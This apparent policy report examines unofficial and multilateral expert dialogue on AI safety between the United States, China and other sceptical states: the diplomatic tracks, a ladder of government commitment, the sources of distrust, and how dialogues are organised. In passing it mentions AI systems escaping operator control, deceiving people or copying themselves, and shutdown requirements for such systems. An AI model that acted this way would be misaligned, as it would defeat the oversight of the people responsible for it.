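# Unofficial and multilateral expert dialogue with states sceptical of AI safety norms

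## What unofficial dialogue is and what it asks of governments

Unofficial dialogue is discussion of a dispute or a common danger among people who do not speak for their governments, such as scholars, scientists, and retired diplomats and officers. Governments use or tolerate it where official talks have stalled or never begun. On artificial intelligence, unofficial dialogue has often been well ahead of official talks. American and Chinese experts, including former officials, have met since 2019 in a dialogue on AI and national security run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In September 2026 two participants published proposals to keep AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own and to open a military hotline for AI incidents, but neither government publicly endorsed them, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards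 for AI risks*. Two months later the two governments had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but the warning mechanism was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### The tracks

Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer, coined the term "track two" in 1981 for unofficial attempts to settle differences. Official diplomacy was "track one". In *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006), he quoted his first definition, "unofficial, non-structured interaction", which rested on the hope that good will and reasonableness can ease a conflict. He tightened the definition in 1987, saying that track two was "in no way a substitute" for relations between governments. It was meant to help leaders by looking for solutions out of public view, free of the demands of formal bargaining, and by preparing public opinion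 so that leaders could take risks.

The 1987 version fits expert talks on AI better than the first, which relied heavily on good will. David Edelman, a former American official, takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. He said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest and that the American and Chinese governments do not trust each other on these issues.

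The United States Institute of Peace defines track 1.5 as a conversation between non-governmental experts and government officials who attend in an unofficial capacity, and track two as one in which no government takes part. Others in the field use the terms more loosely. Peter Jones (2015), in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, counts some meetings as track two even though officials attend in their "private capacities". The stricter usage is more helpful for judging how far a government has committed itself, because a serving official in the room hears things at first hand and may later have to account for having been there. In this report, track one therefore means official talks between governments; track two means talks between people who do not represent their governments, held to inform official policy; and track 1.5 means talks that include both such people and serving officials.

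Jones regrets that track two came to be called "diplomacy", because its participants do not officially represent a state, as diplomats do. Johnny Walsh of USIP observes that many gatherings that have always taken place, such as academic exchanges, are now also called track two. A rise in the number of "track two dialogues" on AI therefore does not necessarily mean that more people are trying to influence governments.

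### What deniability gives each side, and what it costs

Participants in a track two meeting cannot commit anyone outside it. Suppose a retired American officer suggests to Chinese scholars that each country warn the other when one of its AI systems behaves dangerously. If Beijing dislikes the idea, it has no official proposal to refuse. If Washington dislikes it, the State Department can truthfully say that the officer spoke for himself. If both governments like it, their officials can raise it later as their own. Edelman calls this "total deniability". Track two meetings also let experts from a government that doubts a norm find out what the norm would require in practice before the government has to say whether it objects.

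Participants also gain. In *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, George Shultz describes an India-Pakistan dialogue on nuclear weapons that he hosted in 2011. He writes that people who had recently left very senior posts seemed eager to explore ideas they could not have taken up in office, and that the talk was productive, though at times brutal.

But Shultz had been "leery" of such initiatives when he was American secretary of state. More than once he had the State Department tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with one of them. He worried that their deniability would cause confusion, since a listener who cannot tell whether an idea comes from a professor or from the professor's government may guess wrong. In Global Brief's *the future of track two diplomacy* (2015), Jones describes the same fear among officials, that "meddlesome amateurs" will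 lead the other side to think a position has changed when it hasn't.

Participants' remarks are harder to interpret when one delegation is closer to its government than the other. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts. They do not consider this a reason to exclude anyone, and they cite the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists, where Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. A Chinese scholar's remark may carry more official weight than an American's, but the scholar may also have less freedom to say anything new. Deniability then matters more to one side than to the other, and an American who hears a cautious answer cannot easily tell whether it is a personal view or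 the government's position.

Unofficial dialogue requires governments at least to tolerate it, which they have not always done. The US Congress passed the Logan Act in 1799 after a private citizen went to Paris to discuss Franco-American relations. Under the act, any American who, without authority, deals with a foreign government in order to influence it in a dispute with the United States can face a fine or up to three years in prison. But tolerance alone achieves little. Jennifer Staats of USIP argues that unofficial talks work best when they have some connection to the formal policy process, so that officials who attend report back to their agencies and outsiders share what they have learned. Edelman, describing the government side, says that people in government have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and rely on others to do that work. On this view, a government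 has to give the talks some attention and risk some embarrassment if they go badly, but it does not have to give up a position.

### Who chooses the experts, and whom they bind

"Expert dialogue" covers three arrangements that differ in who picks the people.

The think tank, university or foundation that organises a private dialogue chooses the participants, and nothing they agree on binds the states they come from. Guest and colleagues describe one type in detail, a meeting on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its participants come from at least American and Chinese institutions and have mostly technical backgrounds, and none are official representatives.

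An international scientific report has a chair and a team of authors who assess the published evidence. Governments may commission the work, nominate advisers or comment on drafts, depending on the report's rules. A state can accept all of the report's findings and still decline to act. The report constrains governments indirectly, because a government whose nominee helped with the assessment will find it awkward to call the risk imaginary.

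In a United Nations group of governmental experts, members appointed by governments study an issue and try to agree on a report. Edelman, who spent years in one on cybersecurity, says such groups work "in exactly the same way" as track two, because governments can accept some of the result or walk away from it. The comparison is right about legal force but overstates deniability, because a government that chose the expert, and perhaps instructed him, cannot credibly say that he spoke only as a private person. It can still reject the report, but it has to do so openly.

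### The norms at issue

An AI safety norm is a shared expectation, binding or not, about limiting the dangers of AI. Four such norms recur in these forums. Developers should test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, before releasing it. Governments or companies should notify others of serious incidents, including those in which an AI system escapes its operators' control. Developers and states should limit dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. People should keep control of weapons, especially nuclear ones.

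These norms differ widely in what they would require of governments. In 2023 Guest and colleagues listed measures that private dialogues might discuss: safety evaluations before deployment, licences for the largest training runs, tracking of the large clusters of computer chips used for training, and better monitoring of incidents. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the official aims as American and Chinese leaders prepared to meet in November 2026 were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and open a direct channel for serious incidents. Both lists include testing and notification, but only the experts' list includes licensing and chip tracking, which would let a government restrict or inspect development. Agreed wording can also hide disagreement. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of the two experts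 behind the September proposals, wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because otherwise both countries could use the phrase to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

A sceptical state is one that rejects, doubts or stays out of a particular norm or the forum that promotes it. The term is descriptive and implies no judgement of the state's position.

### A ladder of official participation

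A government can take many positions between ignoring a dialogue and signing a treaty that provides for inspections, and it helps to order them by how much the government commits.

1. Participants brief officials. The government receives a memo or a private account of the talks and owes no reply.
2. Officials observe. They sit in, in a personal capacity, and the meeting becomes track 1.5.
3. Governments nominate experts, to a United Nations group or to the advisory panel of a scientific report.
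4. Governments talk. Official delegations meet, which concedes that the subject belongs on the agenda.
5. Governments issue a statement, which others can later quote back at them.
6. Governments set up a working mechanism, such as a hotline that somebody answers.
7. Governments accept checks on compliance, so that the other side no longer has to take their word.

Dialogue can stay unofficial for decades. The United States and Iran have had no formal relations since 1980. DiMaggio describes in *Track II Diplomacy* how Americans and Iranians still met unofficially, more often under President Mohammad Khatami between 1997 and 2005, with limited effect on either government's policy. The best-known example of unofficial dialogue leading to a formal agreement is the Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began with contacts that a Norwegian scholar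 arranged.

Announcements of official talks can suggest more progress than governments have made. Biden administration officials held one meeting with Chinese counterparts on AI, which produced little beyond the conversation itself. Ryan Hass, a former American official who also takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, calls it "shambolic". He says the two sides had not prepared and had different ideas of the agenda. In November 2024, however, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping did agree on a statement that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

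After Xi and President Donald Trump met in September 2026, each government published its own summary of the meeting. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes both. The American summary announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration prefers that term to AI) and a channel for incidents. The Chinese summary affirmed that the two countries can continue their dialogue and that AI must stay under human control. In November, after the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained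 that agreement. It therefore counts as talks and not yet as a statement, because one minister's oral account provides no agreed wording to which either government can be held.

A channel counts as a working mechanism only once messages pass through it. The American and Chinese militaries already have a crisis line, but Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. War on the Rocks notes that the arrangements of September 2026 include no enforcement or verification, and classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make each side more transparent to the other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. A treaty may well be some time away. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology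 Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judges that rebuilding arms control by treaty is unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes. It considers smaller agreements on the use of AI in connection with nuclear weapons more promising.

The ladder measures only commitment, so a briefing that changes a minister's mind may do more good than an empty communiqué. States do not have to climb the rungs in order or stop using the lower ones as they move up. Jones describes some unofficial talks that run alongside official negotiations and others that people set up as an alternative to them.

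### Climbing in one forum and staying out of another

A government's place on the ladder applies to one norm in one forum. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but he has also discussed limits on its military use with Xi. These positions are compatible because the United States helps draft every provision in a bilateral talk, and China accepts the same obligations. In a global body, many other states share the drafting, and a rule might restrict American companies, which lead the field, more than their competitors.

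China's choices show a similar pattern. In November 2026, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, without China. Asked about it, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" and said in the same briefing that Beijing and Washington were still in contact about the leaders' meeting. Had China joined the declaration, it would have done so on terms that others had written, whereas it took part in the leaders' meeting as an equal.

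Smaller states may rank the forums in the opposite order. Delegates in Geneva told Edelman that countries with few resources feel they are subject to AI rules they have no part in writing, and want a say through the United Nations. An intergovernmental body gives them the say that a bilateral channel does not, but it usually leaves out the companies that build the systems.

The topic of a dialogue matters as much as who takes part. Bessent insisted that human involvement in military operations has "nothing to do with competition", and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. A government that expects to lose from a rule on chips can still want to be warned about a malfunctioning system before it mistakes the malfunction for an attack.

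## Why some governments distrust AI safety norms

A government can reject an AI safety norm and still believe that AI is dangerous. On 19 November 2026 President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). In the same speech he ruled out global regulation. President Xi told him later that day that their countries should work together against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Yet Chinese officials and state media had spent much of September accusing Americans of using those risks as an excuse to hold China back.

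Experts who want to win over such governments have to find out what each one objects to, and it may have several objections at once. They gain little by proving again that AI is dangerous.

### Safety as a cover for containment

Many Chinese officials and scholars suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep China behind. Xie Hui, a researcher at a think tank of the Chinese foreign ministry, makes a careful version of this argument in *中国AI威胁论* (2026), an essay on the "China AI threat" narrative. Xie accepts that military AI carries serious security, ethical and legal risks, but objects to double standards. The US Army also studies humanoid robots for reconnaissance and dangerous work, Xie writes, but Western commentators call American research innovation and Chinese research a threat. Xie argues that every country should discuss human control and the risk of misjudgement if military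 AI is dangerous, and that the nationality of the researchers should not matter if the research is normal. Xie adds that talk of a Chinese threat justifies restrictions on Chinese technology, and that people who want restrictions then have a reason to keep talking about the threat.

Some advocates of AI safety also want to contain China. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced models and tighter limits on chip exports to China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his claim that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead". Amodei does not speak for the US government, and he also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. But Chinese officials can find an explicit link between safety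 and containment in his essay.

When Xi met Trump in November, the Chinese delegation was discussing AI safety with American officials who were also restricting China's access to AI hardware. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued new curbs on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump at the meeting with Xi. Their departments had helped draft the curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

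But the suspicion can go too far. Global Times' *Who is bringing geopolitics into global discourse on AI?* treats both chip controls and a "kill switch" bill in the US Congress as products of Cold War thinking. The bill would require developers of the most powerful American systems to make it possible to slow or shut down those systems, which on its face burdens American companies. The editorial is more reasonable in worrying that Washington could cut off foreign customers' access to American models on a whim.

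Several Chinese specialists at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 told Alvin Wang Graylin that if Washington cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). They argued that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to skimp on testing. They have a point about testing, but the same chips would also train more capable models. Graylin also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with regulations, so they might not use any of the extra chips for safety.

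### Losing a lead, or never catching up

The American objection is largely that slowing down would put the country's lead over China at risk. When reporters asked Trump in September whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). He also said that whoever wins the AI race wins in the end (Asharq Al-Awsat, *الصين تهاجم دعوات إبطاء الذكاء الاصطناعي*). If he is right, a rule that slows everyone equally still hurts the leader most, and a rule that a rival evades is worse than no rule. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, concedes that its greatest difficulty is that China or another competitor may not go along.

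The American fear has some basis in the distribution of computing power. According to a United Nations scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. A worldwide cap on the largest training runs would therefore mainly restrict American companies, though a limit agreed with Xi would at least bind China too.

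The United States objects more to mandatory rules than to testing. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The United States had already opposed mandatory rules abroad. Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reported a year before the Shenzhen speech that it had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies.

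A state that is behind has the opposite worry, that a common limit will keep it there. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, thinks Beijing may see ambitious proposals for an AI deal as a covert way to contain China's rise. China appears to be racing to match the American nuclear arsenal before it negotiates limits, and Kimmel considers this a better guide to China's behaviour on AI than past arms-control treaties. According to United Daily News' *陸官方稱 美加劇AI科技失衡*, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, complains that certain countries invoke national security to hold others back through export blacklists, control of technical standards and closed models.

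Washington could see a cap on AI training as benefiting China, while Beijing could see the same cap as guaranteeing American dominance. Experts can estimate which effect is more likely, but if they conclude that one side would lose, that side will have a better-informed reason to refuse.

American sceptics of talks also worry that China gives up very little in negotiations and benefits when they drag on, because nothing changes in the meantime. Kimmel treats this worry as fair but not decisive.

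### Verification and secrets

A promise to limit dangerous AI is worth more if the other side can check it, but checking may reveal how a system works or what it can do. Kimmel describes China as hesitant to offer the transparency that traditional arms control depends on.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least 2024, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *《人民日报》：人工智能不是大国的专利*. Distillation means training a smaller model on the answers of a more capable one. People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, rejected the charge in *技术问题政治化，美国霸权老套路* (2026). It called distillation a common industry practice and said that American companies distil Chinese models too. It also said that China was willing to hold professional talks with the United States on AI.

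This dispute makes inspection harder. To learn whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester has to ask it many questions and study the answers. Distilling a model also involves collecting its answers to many questions, so a government that suspects its rival of theft will be slow to admit the rival's testers. Each country could instead run agreed tests on its own models, but then the other would have to trust the reported results.

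Leaving verification out of an agreement also causes problems. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, since neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

### Who writes the rules

Trump's use of the word "globalist" suggests that he objects to the forum as well as the rules, because he thinks a world body has no business restricting American technology. China accepts that the world needs common rules but objects to small groups of rich countries writing them. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) called for "true multilateralism" with an important role for the United Nations. He also asked countries to help the Global South build its own capacity,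 so that AI does not create "new historical injustice". On this argument, countries that gained little from earlier industrial revolutions should not have to accept rules for the next one from those that gained most.

China has also built its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Graylin and colleagues list Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among its reported founders, but no major Western democracy. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that China is betting on the support of developing countries that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules made elsewhere. She wants to see a broader range of members before she believes that the bet is succeeding.

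The complaint about exclusive clubs applies to both China and the United States. China's foreign ministry warned in September that exclusive blocs hinder innovation, particularly in developing countries, according to Khaama Press' *China warns against AI "fearmongering," says rivalry threatens global AI governance*. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which coordinates supply chains for chips, critical minerals and AI. India was one of the nine partners that joined the United States in the November declaration on AI supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

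These memberships do not show which safety rules a country would accept. Russia's membership of the Shanghai organisation suggests that it will discuss AI governance where Western governments do not set the agenda. India's signature suggests that it is willing to work with Washington on secure supplies. Neither commits the country to safety rules such as testing models before release.

### Distant dangers and present needs

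Before the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means acquiring the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI.

For many developing states this order of priorities is reasonable. A country with no frontier laboratory has no large training runs to license. Many of its people may be among the about 2.2 billion worldwide who are still offline, and AI could help it now with weather warnings or health care. China addresses these needs directly. Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Washington also sells access, and many Pax Silica countries want assurances that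 they will keep access to American frontier models, according to participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

A government can put capacity first without rejecting safety. A regulator needs trained staff to test a model, and a country with no frontier laboratory can still suffer a cyberattack carried out with a model built elsewhere. Scientists who offer to train a country's testers may therefore make more progress with its government than those who ask it to sign a warning about extinction.

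War also pushes AI safety down the agenda. A Kremlin aide said Ukraine was arguably the main focus of President Vladimir Putin's talks with Trump in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chen Yixin concluded from the conflict of the United States and Israel with Iran that the side whose algorithms detect, judge and strike more precisely gains control of the battlefield. Generals who accept this will worry more about having too little AI than about losing control of it.

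China's example suggests that a government's view of a risk depends partly on whether its own companies could cause it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina that while Chinese models lagged, Chinese policymakers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. As the models approached the frontier, officials began to give safety more prominence. Lu leaves open whether the change is sincere or opportunistic.

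Trump has moved less. In the September remarks he compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" who raise scenarios that will not happen.

### When existing law seems enough

Some governments accept the risks but see no need for new rules. Fraud is illegal with or without AI, and the laws of war already forbid deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon. New rules may also be out of date before they take effect, because the technology changes every few months.

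India's government said in its November 2025 AI governance guidelines that existing laws can deal with many of the risks of AI and that the country does not yet need a separate AI law. Other things being equal, it puts responsible innovation ahead of cautionary restraint. Russia has long argued similarly in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where it considers existing humanitarian law sufficient and opposes a new treaty.

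The argument is strongest for harms that a person causes with AI, because a court can apply a familiar law to that person. It is weaker where nobody intended the harm, as when a system escapes its operators' control. Most criminal law also does not require developers to test a model before something goes wrong. Experts can help by working through such cases with a sceptical government's lawyers and asking which existing rule would apply.

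### What "safe", "secure" and "controllable" mean

Governments that agree on the same wording may still want different things from it. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a translator often has to choose between them. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains in DigiChina that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

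China's main committee for cybersecurity standards put several of these aims in one document in 2024. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the document's requirements for generative AI. Providers must treat with caution any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, a requirement that an American safety researcher would readily endorse. They must also suspend a user who enters five illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a day. The content the committee wants to prevent includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Chen Yixin also put political security first when he listed six risks of AI.

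In his July speech, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", his first known public reference to that danger in AI specifically. Arcesati cautions that the speech does not show whether China's leaders worry about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Graylin's contacts close to Chinese regulators told him that, in practice, safety means security and control of information. He expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress and thinks that cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI is more likely to succeed.

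American usage is ambiguous too. Under Trump's June order, the Treasury and two security agencies lead on early access to frontier models, while the institute that sets technical standards is only consulted. An American official who asks for "secure" AI may therefore be thinking more of foreign hackers than of a model that misbehaves on its own. The two governments also describe human control differently. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), while Xi said that AI as a whole should stay under human control. The American wording is narrower and does not specify which military actions count as major.

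The American and Chinese governments could both declare that frontier models must be "secure and controllable" and mean different things. An American laboratory might check whether a model lets its operators shut it down. A Chinese regulator might check whether it refuses to discuss banned political topics, and a Chinese ministry buying software might check whether it runs on domestic chips. One model could pass the first check and fail the other two. Experts can reduce the confusion by agreeing on what to test before they agree on what to call it. At the Shanghai conference, Graylin heard a proposal for shared categories of AI incident and a shared format for reporting them, which would not require the two countries to harmonise their laws. The proposal followed the example of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for avoiding dangerous encounters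 while remaining adversaries.

### What experts can change

Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for official American-Chinese talks on AI safety. The first was seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and the second was six people involved in track two talks or AI safety. Both groups generally thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about nearly all twelve topics.

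The poll cannot settle which group is right, because it covered thirteen people drawn mainly from Kimmel's own contacts. The former officials may be too influenced by past failures, and participants in unofficial talks presumably believe that talks can work. But the gap suggests that expert agreement on the importance of a danger is weak evidence that governments can act on it.

Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, also has modest expectations of official talks. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li suggests that China and the United States could notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. Li does not expect dialogue to change the competitive basis of American strategy towards China. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels that already deal with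 them.

Governments' distrust of AI safety norms can come from disagreements about facts or from conflicts of interest. Better information can convince a Chinese official that a particular test checks only for help with biological weapons, but a chip ban would still be bad for China. How much experts can do therefore depends on which kind of objection they face.

| Objection | Who raises it | What expert dialogue can do | What it cannot do |
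|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules hide containment | China | Draft rules that apply equally to every country; keep tests for specific dangers apart from disputes over chips | Lift export controls or end the rivalry |
| Rules cost a lead or block catching up | The United States, as leader; China, as challenger | Estimate the cost to each side; find measures that slow nobody, such as incident warnings | Make a losing bargain attractive |
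| Verification exposes secrets | China and the United States | Design tests that each country runs on its own models; limit what inspectors see | Make a government trust results it cannot check |
| The forum lacks legitimacy | The United States, of global bodies; China, of Western-led groups; developing states, of rules made without them | Include scientists from excluded countries; carry the same definitions into rival forums | Give a state a vote or a veto |
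| The risk seems remote | Many developing states; Trump, of some scenarios; China until recently | Present evidence from tests and incidents; train local testers | Pay for computers and power supplies, or end a war |
| Existing law is enough | India, on domestic regulation; Russia, on autonomous weapons | Work through cases that existing law may not cover | Oblige a state to accept a new law or treaty |
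| Shared words have different aims | A problem between China and the United States | Define each term by a test that both sides can run | Make the governments want the same thing |

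## Choosing the participants, rules and subjects of a dialogue

The organisers of an AI safety dialogue must decide who pays for it, who attends, what they discuss and what they may repeat afterwards. A sceptical government will judge the dialogue largely by these choices. For example, a Chinese official who suspects that talk of safety is a cover for containing China will want to know who funded the dialogue, while an American official who fears losing the US lead in AI will check the agenda for anything that could teach Chinese engineers something new.

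The most detailed guidance is a 2023 report that Guest and colleagues wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Hardly anyone had studied AI safety dialogues by then, so they drew on comparable events, handbooks on track two dialogue and their own experience of AI governance. The events included the Pugwash Conferences and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed safety guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different sources. The recommendations are best read as informed advice, because neither event closely resembles talks between Americans and Chinese on AI, and the handbooks deal mainly with violent conflicts. Guest and colleagues count only 12 of the 139 Asilomar participants as coming from countries that were not American allies.

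### The money and the guest list

Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because it took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom critics considered biased towards communism. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend funding from foundations with no strong ties to a political party, or to a hawkish or dovish line on the other country. By that standard, a foundation that also campaigns for tighter chip controls would be a poor sponsor for talks with Chinese scientists. A dialogue with neutral funding may still be seen as biased. Some groups shunned Pugwash as too friendly to communism and others as too hostile to it.

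The convener needs people who want to solve the problem, will follow the meeting's rules and are ready to look beyond official positions. They should also have good connections to the people the dialogue is meant to influence. In China it may be hard to find someone both independent and well connected, because a scholar's access to officials may depend on staying close to the official line. One way round this is to invite both a well-connected institute director, who will say little that is new, and a professor with fewer contacts and more freedom. Guest and colleagues also want participants who disagree about the other country, so that neither government can dismiss the group as sympathisers.

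Participants from third countries can make a meeting feel less like a contest between two powers and look less like private diplomacy with an adversary. But agreement gets harder when there are more views to reconcile, and most other countries with leading AI researchers are American allies. Among the ten countries that had produced the most AI research, India was the only third country not clearly allied with Washington. A Chinese scientist may reasonably feel outnumbered if the third-country participants are British, Canadian and Japanese. The organiser could invite people from neutral countries or countries friendly to China, but they might know less about frontier AI.

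The organiser of a regular dialogue also has to decide how many newcomers to bring in each time. Returning participants already know the rules and come to trust each other. Newcomers bring contacts and expertise, which matters when the subject changes, for example from software to biology. The venue can also affect who comes. Visa problems kept some scientists away from Pugwash. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both the United States and China.

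### Confidentiality and shared terms

Most such meetings need some version of the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule protects ideas as well as speakers, because a proposal for reporting AI incidents, for example, can win support in both the United States and China before outsiders learn which country's participant suggested it.

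Secrecy makes it harder to hold participants to account, and it can look sinister. Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, invited journalists and thought their presence made the conference's recommendations more legitimate. Guest and colleagues expect confidentiality to do more good than openness in talks between American and Chinese experts, but as a compromise they suggest that the organiser publish some participants' names and say openly that others are missing. They see no point in hiding the list from governments. But publicity can scare governments. President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash because it feared that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges.

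Participants also need to be clear about what their terms mean. Faulty translations of Chinese policy documents seem to have misled some American readers already, and the word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", could mislead more. Guest and colleagues propose that experts write a glossary before or during the meeting. A shared glossary seems to have helped American and Chinese cooperation on nuclear security. Compiling one for AI would force the experts to say what a "controllable" system does when its operator tells it to stop, and they may discover a disagreement before they base a proposal on the term. Interpreters who know machine learning also help prevent misunderstandings.

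### In the room

A facilitator can point out things that participants have not noticed or do not know. Jones, the track two practitioner, once noticed that each of two groups thought its own side's politics messy and the other side's orderly, so each was waiting for the other to move first. He broke the deadlock by pointing this out. In a dialogue on AI, a facilitator might notice that two people are using "evaluation" to mean different tests, or might tell the group about a research result that only half of them know.

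When the whole group is stuck, a few members with something in common can try talking separately. Jones suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might make more progress together than their larger delegations. Meals and excursions also help, as does honesty about how little influence most participants have. If a researcher supports testing before release and his company then releases an untested model, the others may feel deceived unless they knew he could not speak for the company.

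Talks about danger can also backfire. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe usually assumes that AI will become extremely powerful, and some listeners conclude that their own side should get it first. Guest and colleagues say that they and people they know have seen this reaction repeatedly. They advise facilitators to keep to safety and avoid dwelling on military uses, because national security encourages people to think in terms of winners and losers. This is good advice for a meeting of machine-learning researchers, but other dialogues still need to discuss how to keep AI away from nuclear command.

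### The written product and the briefing

A public summary can show the United States and China that experts in both countries are worried. Guest and colleagues hope this will make it harder for American and Chinese developers to skip safety measures on the assumption that the other side will skip them too. Participants can also use the summary to recommend specific steps, or to list questions that they could not agree on and want researched. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, adopted recommendations from Asilomar's summary statement.

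Guest and colleagues expect most of a dialogue's influence to come from participants' private conversations with their own organisations. Public statements and private memos suit different messages. A joint warning needs signatures and publicity, but a draft procedure for reporting incidents may work better as a short memo that an official can alter and present as the ministry's own work.

Kimmel, the former diplomat, wants Washington to ask for public comments before it holds AI talks with China, as it did in 2026 when it was planning a US-China Board of Trade. It could ask which safety efforts would fail without China's participation. Experts who don't know anyone in the State Department, such as a biologist, could then brief officials too.

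### What scientists and former officials can each do

Scientists and former officials can discuss the same subject quite differently. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings of leading AI researchers, while the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue includes former officials and is more diplomatic in character.

Scientists can discuss whether a test detects deception by a model, or which result should stop a release. Evidence can settle many such questions, which makes it easier for people from rival countries to work on them together. Berg thought that the scientists at Asilomar were especially interested in technical precautions, such as engineering organisms that could not live outside the laboratory, and that this kept them engaged in the rest of the conference. After a dialogue, scientists can take their conclusions to laboratories, companies and standards committees.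 But few of them can say whether a defence ministry would accept inspectors. Scientists are also the participants most likely to know something a rival would like to learn.

Former officials can discuss who would answer a hotline at night, which ministry would object to it, and what wording a president could defend at home, and they can call former colleagues. But they are poorly equipped to judge whether a proposed safety test measures anything, and they may agree on wording that no engineer could turn into a test.

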